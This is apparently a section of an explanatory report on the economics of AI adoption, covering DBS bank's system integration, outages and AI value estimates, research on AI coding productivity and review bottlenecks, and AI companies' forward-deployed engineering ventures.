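In the early 2010s, an outside supplier ran DBS's mainframe, the large central computer that held its main records, and licences cost the bank millions of dollars a year, according to Moor Insights & Strategy's *Singapore Bank DBS* (2023). The paper is on the website of Infosys, one of the bank's software suppliers. DBS moved much of the work to microservices, small programs that each do one job and that engineers can change separately. Most of the figures below come from DBS's *Investor Day 2023* (2023).

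| Step | Dates | Published scale or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up old systems | From 2014 | Software releases rose from 200,000 in 2017 to 770,000 in 2022 |
| Building its own cloud | Three generations: 2016, 2018 and 2020–2022 | Cost per virtual machine fell by 79% |
| Opening APIs | 2018–2022 | APIs for partners rose from about 150 to 1,500 |
| Shared data platform | In use by 2022 | More than 10 separate data stores became one, with over 90% of the bank's data |
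| Teams for customer journeys | Between 2017 and 2023 | 69 journeys and more than 6,000 staff |
| AI models in large numbers | 2022–2025 | From over 600 models to over 2,000 |

A cloud is a pool of computers that many programs share, and a virtual machine is one program's slice of it. In 2016 a virtual machine on DBS's own cloud cost almost twice what Amazon charged, but by 2020–2022 it cost less than half Amazon's price. A manager judging the project on its first results would probably have cancelled it.

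A customer journey is everything a customer does to reach a goal, such as opening an account. Each journey has a team of people from product, marketing, technology, data and operations, led jointly by someone from the business and someone from a support department. A third of the team's targets concern customers, a third business results and a third employees. Joint leadership is one way to address the earlier problem of two departments each testing half of a change and rejecting it.

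DBS reported that its total technology spending rose from S$1.1 billion in 2017 to S$1.6 billion in 2022, staying at about 10% of income. The share spent on building new systems, rather than running existing ones, grew from 36% to 46%. If spending rose evenly, DBS spent about S$3.4 billion on new systems over the six years. Only part of this was for AI, since the same systems also handle payments, loans and the bank's mobile apps.

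DBS still hasn't finished replacing its old systems. Its *CIO statement* for 2025 reports that the bank began a multi-year mainframe programme that year. An organisation can therefore run many AI models while still depending on a legacy system, provided that other programs can access that system's records.

### How a program reaches a bank's records

Suppose a fraud-detection program needs a customer's daily payment limit. It sends an API a request containing the customer's number, the type of data requested and a digital credential that identifies the program. The API checks that the program is allowed to see payment limits, looks up the limit in the core system and returns it in a documented format, such as an amount, a currency and a time. The fraud team does not need to know how the core system stores limits, and DBS can replace that system without rewriting the fraud program as long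 as the API returns the same kind of data in the same format.

DBS has one layer of APIs for its own programs and another for partners. Requests to the internal layer grew from about 200 million in 2018 to 4.1 billion in 2022. This layer supplies data to "workbenches", screens where a credit officer or relationship manager can use several systems with one sign-in. A shared platform for corporate credit cut the time to prepare a credit application by 48%. Much of that saving probably came from connecting systems rather than from AI, so this groundwork can be worthwhile on its own.

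Through the external layer, DBS lent to customers of an Indian payments company with more than 11 million credit card users. Customers saw a pre-approved loan in the company's app and received the money within seconds of passing automatic identity and fraud checks. But a good technical connection does not guarantee that a partnership will last. According to DBS's *CFO statement* for 2025, the bank left some of its Indian partnerships in cards and unsecured lending after the rules changed.

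APIs work well for looking up one customer's data at one moment. Training a model takes millions of past records from many systems, and requesting them one by one would be slow and could overload the systems that serve customers. DBS therefore built a platform called ADA, short for "Advancing DBS with AI", which gathers data from hundreds of systems into one store. Its catalogue defines each field, and its lineage records show which system a figure came from and how it has changed since. Access rules determine which staff can see the data. A companion library called ALAN stores parts of earlier models for other teams to reuse.

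Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, told CFOtech Asia that DBS centralised its data because teams had too many datasets and each team interpreted them differently. However, centralising data does not by itself resolve conflicts between records.

### Matching one company's records

Take an invented company, Tan Brothers Trading, that asks a bank for a larger loan. The bank's lending and payments systems both have records of it:

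| | Lending system | Payments system | Agreed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Internal number 004417 | "TAN BROS TRDG" | Company registration number |
| Balance | Thousands of dollars, at close of business | Cents, up to the minute | Dollars, with a date and time |
| "Late" payment | One day after the due date | 30 days after the due date | Number of days overdue |

A program can convert cents to dollars. Linking the two customer records is harder because another company may have a similar name, so someone may need to look up the registration number once and store it in both systems. People need to decide how to handle the two meanings of "late". Each department may have a good reason for its definition, and a model trained on one will make errors on data that uses the other. Storing the number of days lets both departments keep their definitions.

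Now suppose that the loan decision needs five such matches, with records of the company's loans, payments, cards and deposits and its entry in the official company register. If each match succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole case passes without staff with probability p⁵:

| Success rate of each match | Cases that pass without staff | Cases for staff, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
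| 95% | 77% | 226 |
| 99% | 95% | 49 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 5 |

Raising each match from 95% to 99% cuts the manual work by more than three-quarters, with no improvement in the AI model. A bank that looks at each system separately might therefore be satisfied with 95% and then be disappointed by the process as a whole.

In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent, because a single gap, such as a missing registration number for Tan Brothers, may cause several matches to fail at once. If each match succeeds 95% of the time, the share of cases that pass could be anywhere from 75%, if no two failures fall on the same case, to 95%, if all the failures fall on the same cases. The calculation also assumes that software detects every failure. A match with the wrong company would go through without staff checking it, and could do more harm than a match that visibly failed.

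### From an exported file to live payments

To run live, DBS's fraud model has to draw on more than 300 pieces of information from 10 databases and check over a million payments a day, each in under 10 milliseconds. If matching a payment to its records worked 99% of the time in each database, about 96,000 payments a day would still be missing some information.

In a pilot of a model like this, an analyst might export last year's payments to a file, remove duplicates, fill in gaps and see how many known frauds the model finds. Before the bank can use it on live payments, it has to solve six problems that the analyst could avoid or handle by hand:

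1. **Matching identifiers.** Software must link each payment to the right customer, account and device as it arrives.
2. **Current data.** The file was a snapshot, but a fraudster may have changed the customer's phone number ten minutes ago.
3. **Permission to write back.** A pilot only produces a list of suspicious payments. A live model has to change something in the payment system, so the bank must decide exactly what it may do, such as hold a payment but not send one.
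4. **Logging.** The bank needs a record of the data the model received, the version that ran and the action it took. Otherwise staff cannot explain a blocked payment or undo a mistake.
5. **Handling exceptions.** Unclear cases need to go to someone with the time and authority to decide them.
6. **Monitoring.** Fraudsters change their methods, and another team may change a field on which the model relies. Someone has to check results continually and be able to switch the model off.

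DBS reports that from November 2022 to March 2023, its system released 27% of flagged payments without human intervention, with 99.4% accuracy. If accuracy here means the share of released payments that were genuine, about six in every thousand were fraudulent. Staff still had to deal with the other 73% of flagged payments.

DBS became much faster at getting models into use. Its first model took almost 15 months to develop, according to another article in The Edge Singapore. Computer Weekly's *How DBS is industrialising AI across its business* says 12 to 15 months was once normal, and bank slides in IACPM's *AI and Gen AI developments in Credit Risk* (2024) give 18 months. All three sources say the time later fell to two or three months. By 2025 it was 7 to 10 weeks, which was only slightly faster and still much longer than the bank's goal of two to three weeks.

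This is probably the most direct evidence that the preparation helped, but it is not conclusive. DBS had more than 700 data staff by then, and a bank that has built hundreds of models also gets better at building them.

Newer AI tools still need the same records. Crowdfund Insider's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools to 1,500 Bankers* (2026) describes AI agents that draft credit memos, which banks use to assess corporate borrowers. The agents combine internal records with annual reports and industry research. In August 2026, DBS extended them from a pilot with 150 staff to about 1,500. People review the drafts, so DBS could use the agents without letting them approve loans.

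### What the S$1 billion measures

DBS has published its own estimates of the value of AI for several years. The table also shows what it projected in 2023.

| Year | Models | Uses | Estimated value | Projection made in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | S$35 million | – |
| 2021 | – | – | S$75 million | – |
| 2022 | Over 600 | Over 300 | S$178 million | – |
| 2023 | Over 800 | 350 | S$370 million | S$350 million |
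| 2024 | 1,500 | Over 370 | S$750 million | S$700 million |
| 2025 | Over 2,000 | Over 430 | About S$1 billion | S$1.5 billion |

Forrester's *DBS Bank's Billion-Dollar AI Dream* treats the 2025 figure as an early success, because DBS had said in its 2022 annual report that it hoped to reach S$1 billion within five years. But the figure fell a third short of the bank's 2023 projection.

The value consists of extra revenue, lower costs and avoided losses. DBS estimates it with A/B tests, in which some customers get an AI-based service and a control group does not. Suppose 90,000 customers receive an AI-chosen offer and 2.2% buy, while 2.0% of a control group of 10,000 buy. The offers produced about 180 extra sales (0.2% of 90,000). At S$500 of revenue each, the AI was worth S$90,000. If the bank chooses the control group at random, this method is much better than asking executives whether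 AI helped.

The total is less certain than the result of a single test. If two models influence the same purchase, both tests may count it, so adding up more than 430 uses could count some revenue twice. Revenue is also not the same as profit. The tests compare customers with and without AI at a bank that already has ADA, APIs and journey teams. They do not show what the same AI would add at an unprepared bank, which the earlier test for complements also requires.

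DBS's early value from AI came mostly from extra revenue, and little of it came from automating work. In an article on its digital transformation, the bank divided the 2022 total, rounded to S$180 million, into S$150 million of extra revenue and S$30 million of avoided costs and productivity gains. More than half of that year's value, S$95.5 million, came from using AI to engage retail customers, largely through personalised suggestions called "nudges".

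On a call with analysts in February 2026, Aakash Rawat of UBS asked where the S$1 billion appeared in the accounts (DBS, 2026). Tan replied that the estimate covered "classic AI" and that generative AI and agents were harder to measure. Tan also pointed out that cost growth had slowed to 4% in 2025, after averaging 8% a year, but part of the slowdown came from removing duplicate jobs after mergers in India and Taiwan. Costs stayed at 40% of income in 2025.

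The accounts could hardly settle the matter anyway, because the estimated value of AI grew by S$250 million in 2025, about 1% of the bank's income of S$22.9 billion, while falling interest rates and a stronger Singapore dollar cost it well over S$1 billion. In August 2026, Tan said AI was beginning to add to fee income (CNA, *DBS CEO says AI is beginning to contribute to fee income growth*, 2026).

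### The outages of 2023

DBS remained unreliable after it connected its systems. Fintech News Singapore's *DBS faces 6 months freeze on IT changes* (2023) lists major disruptions on 29 March, 5 May, 26 September, 14 October and 20 October 2023. In November the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, barred DBS from non-essential IT changes and new business ventures for six months. The regulator had already required the bank to hold extra capital by applying a multiplier of 1.8 to its risk-weighted assets for operational risk.

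In a briefing published by DBS (2023), Gupta blamed several of the failures on staff mistakes and bugs in suppliers' software. The new architecture made such errors more dangerous, because a bug in one microservice could cause problems elsewhere. DBS ran important programs in several data centres so that one could take over from another, but the system that copied data between them could copy a fault to all of them. DBS's *CIO statement* for 2023 likewise says that leaving the single mainframe created "a more complex infrastructure".

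If a payment has to pass through 20 services that are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, it works 98% of the time (0.999²⁰). That is over 14 hours of failure a month, compared with 44 minutes for a single service. A bank can avoid most of this with backup routes, and DBS began building them. It also created a test environment close to the live one, added standby systems and separated its payment channels so that one could work when another failed.

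These repairs also took time. The regulator let the six-month pause end on 30 April 2024 but kept the capital requirement (Ang, 2024, *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays*). Two days later, the bank's online services failed again. Any account of what DBS spent to prepare for AI should include these repairs, even though none of the explanations for the outages lists AI as a cause.

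### What a comparison with similar banks would need

Gupta attributed DBS's 20% rise in profit for 2022 to digital transformation, according to a teaching case from SMU, a Singapore university. The bank's best evidence for this is a comparison with its Singapore peers. Its return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) rose from 11.2% in 2015, slightly below their average of 11.7%, to 15.0% in 2022, when their average was 11.5%. So DBS was not simply more profitable than its peers all along.

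AI accounts for very little of that gap. A profit of S$8.2 billion at a 15.0% return implies about S$55 billion of capital. Even if all S$178 million of AI's estimated value that year had been profit, it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to the return, out of a gap of 3.5. DBS attributes 2.5 points of its improvement since 2015 to lasting changes, including 1.6 from deposits. In its calculation, it counted all deposit growth beyond its peers' as a benefit of those changes, though some of that growth may have had other causes, such as the bank's reputation for safety.

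Comparing customers within the bank has a similar problem. In 2022, costs were 34% of income from digital customers in Singapore and Hong Kong and 66% of income from traditional ones. But customers choose how to bank, and those who go digital may be richer or need less help. The ratio for traditional customers rose from 58% to 66% after 2015, which could easily happen if the more profitable ones switched to digital.

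However, DBS used predictive analytics to keep its cash machines stocked before it put its data on one platform. Panchmatia told CFOtech Asia that this had cut the number of times the machines ran out of money from hundreds a day to four or five a month. The task presumably needed good records of the machines, but not a matching customer number in every system. DBS's history therefore suggests that shared data helped it extend AI to many uses, but that not every use had to wait for it.

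A fair test would compare banks of similar size, profitability and past growth that introduced the same AI model, some with connected records and some without. As with the insurer's regional offices earlier, the records would have to differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of management. If the model then cut fraud losses by 24% at the banks with connected records and by 10% at the others, connected records would account for an estimated 14 percentage points of the reduction.

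DBS might be able to run something close to this test itself. It took over Lakshmi Vilas Bank in India and Citigroup's consumer business in Taiwan, each with its own systems. DBS could introduce a model in several lines of business there, then move their records to its platform at different times, with the timing set for purely technical reasons. It could then compare the model's A/B results before and after each move. Senior management would be the same throughout, which is the hardest condition to meet when comparing separate banks.

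## Software development, where the work is already digital

DBS spent about a decade connecting its systems and gathering its records in one place. Software teams have had much of this for years, because programmers write, store and discuss their work in software. Their results suggest that digital, connected work is not enough on its own for AI to pay. They write much more code than before, but a study of 718 firms found no clear rise in the work they completed, and it points to slow code review as the main reason.

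### Why programming suits AI

Suppose the insurer's website rejects claims dated 29 February, and a programmer asks an AI agent to fix it. The agent finds the rule in the code that checks dates, changes it and runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the software still works. One test fails because the change broke the deadline calculation, so the agent corrects that and runs the tests again. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it is added to the main code.

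An AI agent can work on software because code is text, which AI models handle well, and because tests show within minutes whether a change has broken something. A version control system stores every change, so the programmer can see what the agent did and undo it. A coding agent usually starts with this log, whereas a bank has to build one before a fraud model can safely act on live payments. Feedback is also much slower in claims handling, where an insurer that wrongly rejects a claim may find out months later or never.

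But programming also suits AI for reasons unrelated to how well a firm has prepared. AI developers can train models on vast amounts of public code and use automatic tests to reward correct answers during training. If AI helps programmers more than it helps claims clerks, the models may simply be better at programming.

### The AI companies' own figures

AI companies should be the easiest case, since they make the models and do most of their work in software. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the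 results (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

These companies have a reason to emphasise such numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, so a high share of AI-written code is also part of its case to investors.

OpenAI's report of November 2026 is more informative because it estimates how often agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

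| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that the rise may not come only from better agents, because researchers may have changed the work they handed over. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

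Both kinds of work are fully digital, and researchers at the same company gave them to the same sort of agents, so digitisation can't explain the gap. Nor is it enough for reliable automation. Serving code may be harder because it has to run fast on many machines at once, and some faults appear only under heavy use. The serving tasks may also have been longer.

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a task takes a person 180 minutes, and the person must redo it whenever the agent fails. If checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, an agent that succeeds 25% of the time saves 25 minutes on average (0.25 × 180 − 20), while one that succeeds 79% of the time saves 122. If checking takes an hour, the first agent wastes 15 minutes per task on average and the second still saves 82. Good automatic tests make checking faster, so they can make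 even a mediocre agent useful.

### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the output

Someone has to maintain every line of code, so a programmer who does the same job in 50 lines instead of 500 has usually done it better. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, acknowledges that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret.

Readers discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggest an upper limit on the gains from faster coding. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing projects and reviewing results, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects. If projects stayed the same size, that would take only twice as much code. If code has grown 45-fold, each project must now contain more than 22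 times as much code, or the other work must have become faster too.

The extra code may include useful experiments, tests and trial versions that were not worth the effort before. But the average line of code is probably worth much less than it used to be.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff saw confidential evidence on how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

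Outside the AI companies, code has also grown much faster than finished software. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but increased releases, the versions developers publish for others to use, far less. DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026), apparently about the same research, reports a 17-fold increase in code and about 30% more software among 100,000 developers. Releases are also an imprecise measure, since one can contain a small repair or a year's work, but they are closer than lines of code to what users receive.

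### METR's trials, and why developers stopped agreeing to work without AI

In early 2025, AI could slow good programmers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

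The trial measured the time to finish each task, including any corrections after review. Since the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not improve the result. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%.

These projects were about as mature in their use of software as any workplace could be, with over a million lines of code on average, a full history of changes and strict review. One probable reason for the slowdown was that, even here, the developers knew things about their projects that no one had written down, so the AI could not use them.

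The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025, METR began a second study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
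| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither later result is statistically distinguishable from zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it.

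Leaving out the few tasks that AI shortens most can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10%, and one twenty-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks to a study, the measured saving is 10%.

Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence about the size of the gain and began redesigning the study.

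METR's newer pilot trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This shows how much a better model can help on one task without any change in the organisation around it. But the task had a clear numerical goal, and nobody had to approve the result or decide whether the task was worth doing.

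### Where the extra code gets stuck

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) provide the best evidence on whole firms. They used records on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, supplied by Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. For instance, if code output rose by 40% in the first group and 10% in the second, they would attribute the extra 30 percentage points to AI.

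They studied agents separately from assistants, which only suggest code as a person types or chats.

| | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks completed and put into use | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant), 12% at most |

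The increase in code is much smaller than among the 100,000 developers, probably in part because these figures are averages for whole firms, including people who rarely use the tools. Even so, much of the extra code did not become finished work. Chen and Stratton also checked whether the tasks had become larger, which would have hidden a gain, and found no sign that they had.

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review work therefore grows faster than the number of pull requests. If a team has 23% more pull requests and each takes 10% longer to review (the 10% is an invented figure), its review work grows by 35%. A developer who used to spend eight hours a week on reviews would need almost eleven, which uses up some of the time saved on coding.

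The study is not an experiment, because firms chose when to adopt AI. Chen and Stratton assume that the timing depended on things like legal and security checks, not on how fast a firm was about to grow. Completed tasks are also an imperfect measure, since two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in value. Many firms had used agents only briefly when the data ended, so they may not yet have reorganised their reviews. But these firms already recorded their code, tasks and meetings in software that Jellyfish could read, so a lack of digital records is unlikely to explain the missing output.

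Other data also suggest that review has become harder. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The fall is so steep that some of it may come from different respondents or higher expectations. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers managing and correcting AI output.

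Automatic tests do not remove the need for review, because they check only what someone thought to test. The fix for 29 February could pass every test and still let customers claim for a storm that hasn't happened yet. A reviewer or a second AI agent might notice this. Firms can also use AI to ease other bottlenecks. According to OpenAI's September report, after coding agents became good at solving problems with the company's research systems, researchers asked for help less often on an internal channel, and one support team stopped holding its help sessions.

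### DORA's survey and the idea of AI as an amplifier

DORA, a Google research programme, studies what makes software teams effective. Its 2025 report drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and on interviews. Its main conclusion was that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses.

According to Sev's summary, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (2026), 90% of developers used AI at work and over 80% felt more productive. Greater use of AI was associated with faster software delivery, but also with a higher share of changes that caused failures or needed repair.

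The report links better results from AI to several conditions, some of which resemble DBS's preparation. One is a good internal platform, a shared set of tools that let developers test, secure and release code without waiting for another team. About 90% of organisations already had a platform, so how good it is probably matters more than having one. Another condition is internal data that AI tools can use, such as design documents and records of past decisions. This data could supply some of the unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked in METR's first trial, if someone writes it down.

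Teams also did better when they worked in small batches. If an agent changes 1,000 lines at once and the website stops working, the fault could be anywhere in them. If the team releases the same work as ten changes of 100 lines, it can usually undo the last change and search only those 100 lines. Agents make large changes tempting because they produce them quickly.

Calling AI an amplifier is a stronger claim than calling it a complement, because it implies that AI can make a badly organised team worse off. DORA found that AI was associated with worse performance in teams that paid little attention to what their users needed, and with better performance in teams that paid close attention.

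But the evidence comes from surveys. The same people described their use of AI, their platform and their team's performance, and someone who likes their employer may rate all of these highly. Well-managed firms may also have good platforms and good results without one causing the other, as in the studies of computers in the 1990s. And developers can be badly wrong about their own speed, as they were in METR's first trial. The Faros records do not depend on such impressions, but they cannot show what caused the changes either.

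A further DORA report, from May 2026, examined the return on AI spending. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) describes a productivity J-curve in which output dips for one to three months before it climbs. In American manufacturing, by comparison, the recovery was still incomplete after four years. A shorter dip is plausible because software teams can change their tools and procedures more easily than factories can, but the incomplete gains that Chen and Stratton found suggest that output has not yet started to climb at every firm.

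### Deciding what to build

As coding takes less work, choosing what to code becomes a larger part of the job. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agents' time for every day of human work, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents produced. Researchers still decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Over the preceding six months, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

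OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the work that is hardest to automate, and expects that work and computing power to become the main limits on progress. Its researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In answer to a hypothetical question in the November report's survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep them. This is an opinion, not a measurement of output, but it suggests that the agents do more than produce extra code for people to review.

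## Integration teams, connectors and agents that operate screens

Coding agents give reviewers too much to read, but they could also make preparation much cheaper. An agent that can write software might build the insurer's missing API, convert its legacy system and match its customer records. Or it might use the same screens as the clerks, without needing any of those changes. The insurer would then have little reason to spend a decade on preparation, as DBS did. But so far AI companies have relied on people for much of this work, and in 2026 they committed billions of dollars to putting engineers inside their customers' firms.

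### Nine billion dollars for integration

On 4 May 2026, Anthropic and three investment firms (Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs) announced a company that would install AI for mid-sized organisations. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives community banks and regional health systems as examples of customers that could benefit but lack the staff to build such systems. The company had $1.5 billion in backing. In July its owners named it Ode with Anthropic (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). A week after the May announcement, OpenAI launched its Deployment Company with more than $4 billion and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and other AI deployment specialists (OpenAI, 2026).

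Amazon then committed $1 billion and Microsoft $2.5 billion, bringing the total to about $9 billion in ten weeks, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. Forrester concludes that customers' readiness, as well as model quality, now limits the AI companies' growth.

This spending is better evidence than a press release, because the companies will lose money if they are wrong about the bottleneck. But they also sell the solution, and they can earn more from customers who use their models heavily, whether or not those customers become more profitable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch AI Deployment Arms to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Chandler, 2026) connects both launches to the companies' need for revenue. Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, has said that it is easy to imagine Ode as a trillion-dollar company (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone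 launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*).

Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said the new company would tackle "one of the most significant bottlenecks to enterprise AI adoption", according to Fortune (2026). But Blackstone has invested in at least six of Ode's customers as well as in Ode, so if the tools don't work, it loses through those customers some of what it earns from Ode.

### What engineers do inside a customer's firm

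The AI companies call these staff forward-deployed engineers. In a typical project, OpenAI's engineers first look for where AI could be most valuable, then choose a few processes with the customer's managers. They build and test a system for each process and connect it to the customer's data, software and controls. OpenAI plans to rethink these processes "from the ground up", while in Anthropic's example, a group of medical practices, the tools fit into the way staff already work.

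At the insurer, the engineers might sit with the clerks for a week and find that record lookup is slow because the policy system has no API. They would build a connection to it and collect a few hundred past claims with known correct answers to test the AI before anyone relied on it. They would also have to agree with the supervisor which claims the AI could send straight to payment. The insurer would otherwise have had to do this digitisation, data alignment and process redesign itself.

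Much of the effort goes into finding out how the work is really done. Forrester argues that most companies keep decades of business rules in spreadsheets, exceptions and the heads of long-serving staff. AI agents can read the spreadsheets but not rules that nobody has written down, so Forrester overstates the problem when it says they can't read any of it. Uber's chief technology officer, whom Forrester cites, found that process diagrams and documents were not enough to automate the work, so the company sent 30 of its own engineers to watch staff in finance, legal and human resources for two weeks at a time. One financial report that had taken two days then took ten minutes.

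Finding enough engineers is difficult. *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Deployment Company had about 200 people in August 2026. Even if all of them were engineers working in teams of three, they could run fewer than 70 projects at once, while the company's investors and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Anthropic has announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 deployment engineers by the end of 2027. The companies' need for so many people suggests that AI cannot yet do this work unaided.

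### The first results

The published results come from the companies that sell the service and from their customers. The first three cases below come from an October 2026 post by Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's team of embedded engineers. 华尔街见闻's *在OpenAI当FDE是什么体验？* carries the post in Chinese translation. The bank's result comes from 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, an account of a Wall Street Journal report. The last case, from Ode, comes from Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French summary of an article in The Information.

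| Customer | Work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A chip maker | Writing targeted tests of chip designs | About 48% less time |
| A group of accounting firms | Preparing tax returns | About 50% more returns with the same staff |
| A telecoms company | Answering customers' calls | Score on the main test up from about 60% to over 90% |
| BBVA, a Spanish bank | Analysing credit risk | Accuracy up from under 60% to 80% |
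| LogicGate, a software company | Setting up new customers | 90 days or less, down from 120 |

None of these cases has a control group, and companies tend to publicise their successes. BBVA is also a founding partner of the Deployment Company. Some of the results are gains on single tasks, and the gain for the whole process can be much smaller. According to Jarvis's post, checking chip designs is up to 70% of the work on a chip. If writing targeted tests were a fifth of that checking (an invented share), cutting the time spent writing them by 48% would save up to about 6.7% of the work on the whole project (0.7 × 0.2 × 48%).

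The telecoms project is also evidence that integration is not the only thing holding AI back. OpenAI's engineers had already built the company a customer-service platform, but when the company wanted to extend it to voice calls, the model was not good enough at following instructions or using software tools. OpenAI's researchers spent six months improving the model to reach the required standard, a delay that even perfect customer records would not have prevented.

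LogicGate is a poor test of whether outside engineers can rescue an unprepared firm. It sells risk and compliance software, and its chief executive, Diego Panama, credits strengths it had before Ode arrived. In Ode and LogicGate's *Ode with Anthropic and LogicGate Announce Partnership*, he called the firm's "experience, connected data, and implementation best practices" the differentiator. The project also cost a few million dollars, although LogicGate owns the resulting agent and can sell it to others.

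Fewer than 10% of Ode's several dozen customers pay fees that depend on results, though Ode wants to increase that share. A firm must first agree with the customer on a starting point and on how to measure the gain, so even a firm that is confident of its results may not accept such fees often. Hyde, a competitor of Ode, ties nearly half of its contract revenue to results.

The best evidence that AI is reducing the need for this work comes from the chip project. OpenAI's engineers had spent months writing custom software for each use. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, improved, they rebuilt the tools around Codex and removed about 90% of the custom code. In a case from August 2026, the first installation took two months and extending it to a second team took one day. The second team still needed its own data connections and tests, but it could copy what the first team had worked out. A new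 customer with different systems and definitions might well need two months again.

### Scripts that click and agents that look

An insurer whose policy system has no API can still automate record lookup if software uses the screen as a clerk would. The older method is scripted screen automation, which vendors sell as robotic process automation. A programmer writes a fixed series of actions, such as opening the policy screen, typing the policy number into the second box and copying whatever appears beside "Cover starts". This is quick to set up and leaves the old system unchanged.

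The script works only while the screen stays the same. If an update adds a box above the policy number, the script may type the number in the wrong place and stop or, worse, copy the wrong date and carry on. Repairs also take time. If the insurer has 50 scripts that each use four screens, and each screen changes twice a year in a way that breaks them, it would need 400 repairs a year. At half a day each, they would keep one person busy almost full-time.

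AI agents that operate screens avoid much of this problem. The agent receives an image of the screen, the model chooses the next click or keystroke, and the process repeats with a new image until the task is finished. If the box for the policy number has moved, the model can usually find it from its label, as a person would.

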